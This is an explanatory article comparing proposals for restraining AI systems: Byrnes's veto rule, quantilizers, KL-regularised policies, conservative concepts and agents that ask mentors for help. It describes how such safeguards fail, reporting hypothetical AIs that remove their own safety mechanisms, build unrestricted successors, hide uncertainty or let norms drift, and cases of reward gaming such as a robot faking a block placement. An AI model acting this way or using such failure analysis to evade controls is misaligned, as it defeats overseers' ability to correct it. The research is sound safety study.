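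The AI might also come to see the mechanism as an obstacle and try to remove it. Byrnes says every safety feature of a self-aware AGI has this problem. He tentatively suggests locating, within the AI's world-model, the concept of having the mechanism, and keeping the reward prediction for that concept positive. This again requires interpretability, and the prediction would have to stay positive as the AI kept learning.

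Byrnes hopes that conservatism would protect the AI's motives from one another. An AI with conflicting motives may be tempted to delete one of them, much as someone might want to get rid of an inconvenient conscience. Under a veto, the threatened motive can block the plan. If the AI values honesty, the thought "I will stop caring about honesty" should include a piece with a very negative score. The veto could protect itself in the same way, as long as the AI realises that removing it would lead the AI to do things it now dislikes.

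The protection is weaker against gradual change, which may never appear as a plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating an AI that wants both to maximise pleasure and to follow social norms. The pessimist fears that the AI will slowly shift the norms until they allow what it already wanted. The optimist replies that the AI's desire to follow norms would also lead it to think ahead and would weigh against this. Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible in practice but not inevitable, and that the outcome depends on the balance between the motives. A veto would help the norm-following motive only if the AI noticed the drift.

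### How Byrnes's confidence changed

In April 2021 Byrnes said he was "hanging an awful lot of hope" on conservatism or something like it, because it solved several problems for which he had no other ideas, though he also called it a very sketchy proposal with many glaring gaps.

By 2022 it had become one of several possible responses to an edge case, and he said he knew of no good answer. He now thought it would be much better for an AGI to keep gathering information to reduce its uncertainty, while staying highly conservative about whatever uncertainty remained. His January 2026 revision made only minor changes and kept that assessment. He still described himself as "pretty stumped" by the wider problem of controlling an AGI's motives directly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he is much more pessimistic about that approach than about building an AGI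 with something like human social instincts. That comparison does not assess the veto itself, which he had earlier suggested could also keep an AGI with social instincts from drifting.

### Agents that ask for help

Byrnes has no theorem or experiment to support his fallback. Other researchers have studied agents that hand control to a mentor when they are unsure, though most of these agents react to unfamiliarity rather than to inner conflict.

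*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many possible world-models. The agent takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across them. Byrnes's rule also uses a minimum, but takes it over the pieces of a plan rather than over world-models. The agent calls its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

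Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, there is a world-model that fits everything the agent has seen so far but predicts zero reward forever after the event. The agent can't refute this model without causing the event. If β is high enough, the agent will probably keep the model in its set and give the event a worst-case value of zero. It will then do something else or call the mentor, so it will probably never be the first to cause the event.

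This approach addresses the gap about starting values, because designers don't have to define a catastrophe or teach the agent to dislike it, as long as the mentor would never cause one. It also addresses paralysis, since Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. But they assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the agent is impractical to compute unless those models are very simple. The required caution can also be extreme. If the doom-predicting model starts with a probability of one in a million, their formula guarantees a risk below 1% only when β exceeds 0.99999999.

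*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it expects good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a lot to lose. It yields to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make it yield.

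They prove that the agent almost always matches its best mentor and defers for safety only a limited number of times on average. With a large enough L, it will never be the first to cause any event that a short program can detect, but the L needed doubles with each extra bit in the program. The agent also blocks harmless novelty, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. And it might build a successor without these restrictions, which is close to Byrnes's worry about an AI that removes its own safety mechanism.

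*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by the Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut, sets out a research agenda in which agents detect unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, any agent either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's answer in one situation remains nearly as good in similar ones, the total added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking can both approach zero over time.

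*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. These theorems address paralysis, since the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. They leave the detector problem open because they assume the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are.

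Experiments suggest that this assumption matters. Plaut describes tests in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent trained on levels with a coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask an expert to take over. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple methods did best: asking when the agent had no strongly preferred action, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second method makes a request more likely the longer a level takes, and it works only because running to the wall does no harm. CoinRun is also a warning for Byrnes's scheme, because if the agent had learned only to run right, it would feel no conflict about ignoring the coin.

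Results with language models were more encouraging. Plaut's team gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools and told them when they should quit. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Models can therefore quit without losing much helpfulness, at least on one benchmark with another language model as the judge. The team had not yet tested whether a general instruction to be safe would work as well as the option to quit.

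Plaut and Sarah Liaw have also studied an agent with no mentor, which comes closest to the do-nothing default. At each step it can act or abstain, and abstaining always earns zero. It starts with familiar situations and cautiously explores less familiar ones, and its average shortfall from the best possible policy approaches zero. The proof requires that rewards never drop suddenly as situations become stranger and that situations arrive independently of one another. An AGI whose actions affect which situations it faces next would break the second condition.

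Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends his approach as part of training, in which designers leave the agent unsure of its true objective so that it has a reason to ask. This has the same problem as Byrnes's AI that wants to ask, because the training has to produce an agent that actually cares about the answer.

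## Comparison with quantilizers and conservative concept boundaries

Several years before Byrnes's post, other researchers had proposed two ways to restrain an AI that searches for high-scoring plans. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in a distribution that people trust. A conservative concept boundary keeps an AI close to the examples from which it learned. Byrnes mentions neither in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. The three methods rely on different evidence that a plan is safe: the AI's own objections for Byrnes's veto, people's usual behaviour for a quantilizer, and resemblance to approved examples for a conservative concept.

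### Painting one car pink

Both older ideas grew out of an interest in mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without pushing its score as high as possible. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Its page *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of asking an AGI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would paint the car and stop, while a harder optimizer might fill galaxies with pink cars.

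Capping the score doesn't solve this. Suppose the AI gets one point if at least one car is pink and no extra points for additional pink cars. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so painting another million cars might still raise its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999. Designers could tell it to accept any plan that scores above 0.95, but extreme plans would also qualify. Such an AI might even rewrite itself as a maximizer, since that would also get the car painted. Part of the open problem is therefore to find a kind of mildness that the AI would not abandon by changing itself or building a more aggressive helper.

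Byrnes's veto is mild only in a loose sense. It would stop the AI from filling galaxies with pink cars if the AI disliked destroying people's homes, but the AI would still pick the highest-scoring plan that passed. Designers could have it choose at random from the plans that pass, but that would help only if most of those plans were harmless, which the veto doesn't guarantee.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that an AI choose its actions from a pool with a known origin. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of her work, describes this pool as a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, its estimate of how well each will serve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping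 the relative weights. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base distribution allows.

The safety argument is short. Write p(a) for the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q can make each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely:

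Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any hidden cost of an action, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

A 0.01-quantilizer therefore has at most 100 times the expected cost of the base distribution, even if the costs are unknown. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a strategy made an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the guarantee would fail if that action were the only costly one. The best strategy within this limit gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

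The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people would take a disastrous action once in 100,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would take it at most once in 1,000. Over a thousand independent decisions, its chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%, compared with about 1% for the people it imitates.

A quantilizer limits risk less effectively when a harm requires several actions and it chooses each one separately. Suppose people cleaning a floor use both bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner once in 10,000 times. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses a whole cleaning plan at once can raise this to one in 1,000. If it chooses each product separately, it can multiply the risk by ten at each choice, raising it to one in 100. With enough choices, the limit becomes meaningless. Treating a long project as a single choice avoids this, but requires a base distribution over entire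 projects.

In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined the assumption about hidden losses. He splits an agent's true performance into the explicit reward that the designers specified and an implicit reward that they left out. He assumes that human demonstrations lose at most k in implicit reward on average. If implicit reward can be very negative but never positive, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions is guaranteed at least its average explicit reward minus k/q, while pure imitation is guaranteed at least its own average explicit reward minus k. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, quantilizing improves the guarantee only if the average explicit reward of the top tenth of actions is more than 9 points above that of all actions.

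The result changes when the implicit reward can also be positive. If hidden losses are limited and hidden gains are not, either imitation or optimization offers the best guarantee. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, suppose a hospital robot gets points for the number of patients it treats per hour. Its human teachers wash their hands, which loses them points but prevents infections. They also do some harmful things, but on balance they do well. A quantilizer trained on their behaviour may drop the slow hand-washing routines and keep the harmful ones. An AI with wide influence could easily be in this position, because ordinary human actions have large good and bad effects that nobody has written down.

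Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the explicit reward was misleading. In Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to reach a finish line quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right. In Video Pinball, it could pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Quantilizers beat agents that maximized the explicit reward in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, where the agent controls a one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a misleading reward, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitating people.

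A quantilizer also needs a base distribution. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would do the task. The model might instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good. As q shrinks, the quantilizer also reaches less likely outputs, which could include the plans of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant scientist. The method also takes a lot of compute, since getting a plan from the top 1% requires roughly 100 samples and getting one from the top 0.01% requires roughly 10,000. A commenter replied that the aim was to be safer than an ordinary maximizer, not safer than the language model, but agreed that an unsafe training distribution was a serious weakness.

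Interest in building quantilizers has been limited. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limited optimization to be cost-effective, because it holds back all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. A veto is more selective in principle, since it blocks only plans that conflict with an intuition.

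### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers have used a related method widely when training language models with reinforcement learning. They start with a base policy, usually a model that imitates human text, and penalise the trained model for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / β(a)]

Here π is the new policy and β is the base policy. The divergence measures how much more likely π makes the actions it takes, on average, using a logarithmic scale in nats. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, so its divergence is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. But a policy with a small divergence can still make a few rare actions vastly more likely.

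*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. It treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are not extremely rare, a policy can find a few vastly overrated actions and take them only occasionally. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its divergence from the base policy stays close to zero and its usefulness no higher than the base policy's. When errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, optimization can work well.

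They also analysed an agent that picks at random among actions above a reward threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer with a small q. If the reward errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns the agent's usefulness to the base average, because nearly every action above the threshold is there due to error. In tests on two openly available reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. But the researchers expect the independence assumption to fail in practice, and future reward models could have heavier tails.

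Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) challenge the idea of staying close to human behavior more directly in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They point out that the base policy is only a prediction of what trusted people would do. In a new situation, a careful predictor must be uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. An agent seeking reward can exploit that probability.

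Their proof considers an idealised predictor that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the people's behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until an unprecedented event, then switches to seeking reward. No past evidence can distinguish the two. If, for illustration, the switch adds 20 bits of code, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight, however much data the predictor has seen. A real switch would need more code, but the agent can wait for an event that is simple to describe. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but their number falls extremely slowly.

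Cohen and colleagues then trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. When allowed a total of 20 nats of divergence from the base policy per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, which was apparently more than the agent could earn by talking. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the base model's teaching to this agent's 88.7% of the time. Even an allowance of 10 nats made the teaching worse.

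The experiment used a handful of training runs with models that are now old, and the researchers say it does not confirm their whole theory. It does show that an agent can stay fairly close to an imitator by the formal measure while behaving in a way that few real teachers would. A quantilizer with a learned base distribution has the same problem, because its limit applies to the predictor's probabilities, not the real ones.

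The proposed remedy looks more like Byrnes's veto. Cohen and colleagues summarise it as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put an action at 10%, 8% and 0%, the action gets 0%, and the agent cannot take it under any finite KL allowance. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. As long as the true model is in the set, the agent's base policy never makes an action more likely than the trusted person would.

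Each model of the person has a veto here, whereas in Byrnes's scheme each of the AI's intuitions has one. This difference matters in unfamiliar situations, where models of a person tend to make different predictions, which triggers a request for help, while an AI using Byrnes's scheme may have no relevant intuitions. But an agent that relies on models of a person gives up some of its ability to do things no human would think of. Nobody yet knows how to compute a faithful version of such an agent, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to trust a handful of neural networks as a substitute when a catastrophe is possible.

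### Conservative concepts and plans

Yudkowsky's idea, which stays closest to what is familiar, starts with how an AI learns what its goal means. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a simple definition that fits the given examples and admits as few other things as possible. In its example, the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit an unknown rule, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple and matches these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and admits only nine numbers. "All primes between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and admits seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it is just a list, so the AI could never use it to recognise a new example.

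One commenter suggested that this was just an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. That penalty isn't enough in the number example, because "all odd numbers" produces no false positives on the seven numbers given, so the penalty would never apply. The designers have to penalise a category for how many things it includes that the AI has not seen.

The burrito problem is a more practical version. An AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the examples contained poison, the simplest rule that fits them won't necessarily exclude it. Showing the AI a burrito with botulinum toxin might teach it to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding an example with ricin might still not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would instead require the new burrito to be very much like the good ones,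 which contain no poison, so the designers wouldn't have to think of every poison.

The concept has to apply to the burrito itself, not to a picture of it, because a poisoned burrito can look perfect. A comment on Arbital's list of open problems describes a case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put one there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, where it looked inserted on camera. Adding information about the robot's joints fixed the problem.

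Yudkowsky applies conservatism to methods as well as goals. Under conservative planning, an AI would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building tiny machines to assemble it, because cooking is how burritos are normally made. If an unusual step had large advantages, the AI could flag it and ask the user to check. Conservative planning catches unfamiliar steps even when the AI feels no conflict about them. Byrnes's 2020 post has nothing equivalent, although the low-probability signal on his 2022 list comes close.

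Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. He considered it hopeless to rely on an AI generalising "burrito" correctly from examples. But if a judge can actually decide whether something is a burrito, he argued, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it, because making definite burritos earns reward. Ordinary learning should then be enough to produce the caution.

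Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that knew about every poison and that the AI could not take over. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI making the burrito. If the judge checked 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computation on each one and still keep the total manageable. He thought this would probably work but called it the biggest open problem in his approach.

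Byrnes's argument is strong where mistakes do little harm and the judge is reliable. It is weaker for irreversible mistakes, because a judge that checks one burrito in a hundred will usually miss the first poisoned one. The veto has the same weakness. A judge able to recognise every bad plan would make his rule largely unnecessary, and he proposed the rule because he did not expect to have such a judge.

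Yudkowsky worries that a powerful search for the best plan inside a conservative boundary may find whatever dangerous cases the boundary still contains. He suggests treating a plan as suspicious if it is the only conservative one with some special property that the AI was looking for. But every plan an AI chooses is special in that the AI chose it, which he admits could lead to strange problems of self-reference.

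### Two ways to clean a floor

The three methods compare as follows.

| | Veto rule | Quantilizer | Conservative concepts and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designers supply** | An AI with the right dislikes, scored separately | A trusted base distribution, a ranking and a value for q | Good examples and measures of simplicity and unusualness |
| **Restricts** | Plans to which an intuition objects | How much more likely any action can become | Goals and steps unlike the examples |
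| **Guarantees** | Nothing proved | Expected cost at most 1/q times the base level, per choice, if hidden costs are never negative | Nothing proved |
| **Fails when** | No intuition objects, or some intuition always does | The base distribution is unsafe, or risks build up over many choices | Harm fits inside the boundary, or useful novelty falls outside |

Suppose an AI has to clean a floor and thinks of a harmless brush with a shape that nobody has tried. Byrnes's veto would let the plan through if its pieces all had positive scores, and this is the kind of case the veto handles best. A quantilizer would rarely choose the brush. If people would think of it one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would use it at most one time in 10,000. A conservative planner would probably flag it, and the user could approve it after a short delay.

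Suppose the AI considers mixing bleach with the ammonia-based cleaner. As before, the veto stops the plan only if the AI predicts the toxic gas. A conservative planner that checks one step at a time would miss the danger because each product is familiar, but one that checks combinations might detect that people don't use these products together. The quantilizer has the advantage here because people rarely mix them, and it inherits that habit without any knowledge of the chemistry. It loses much of this advantage if it chooses each product separately, and all of it if people use the harmful combination every day.

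### Combining the methods

A quantilizer and a veto can fail for different reasons, so using both should help more than adding another intuition to the veto. But the order matters, because removing vetoed plans from the base distribution first makes the remaining plans more likely. If only 1% of plans survive the veto, a 0.01-quantilizer can make a surviving plan up to 10,000 times as likely as people would, instead of 100 times.

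It would be safer for the AI to draw one plan from the quantilizer, apply the veto, and do nothing if the plan fails. No action then exceeds the original limit of 1/q. Letting the AI draw again until something passes would weaken the limit in the same way as filtering first, so the do-nothing default is needed to preserve it. A conservative planner could flag unusual steps in the plans that pass.

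This combination would also be milder than Byrnes's rule, since the AI would no longer choose the highest-scoring plan that passes the veto. However, it would seldom use the new brush, and a base distribution of human plans would make the inventions Byrnes hopes for unlikely from the start. Designers might use the full combination for actions in the world and only the veto for private brainstorming, but then they would have to stop the AI from acting on its ideas before anyone had checked them.
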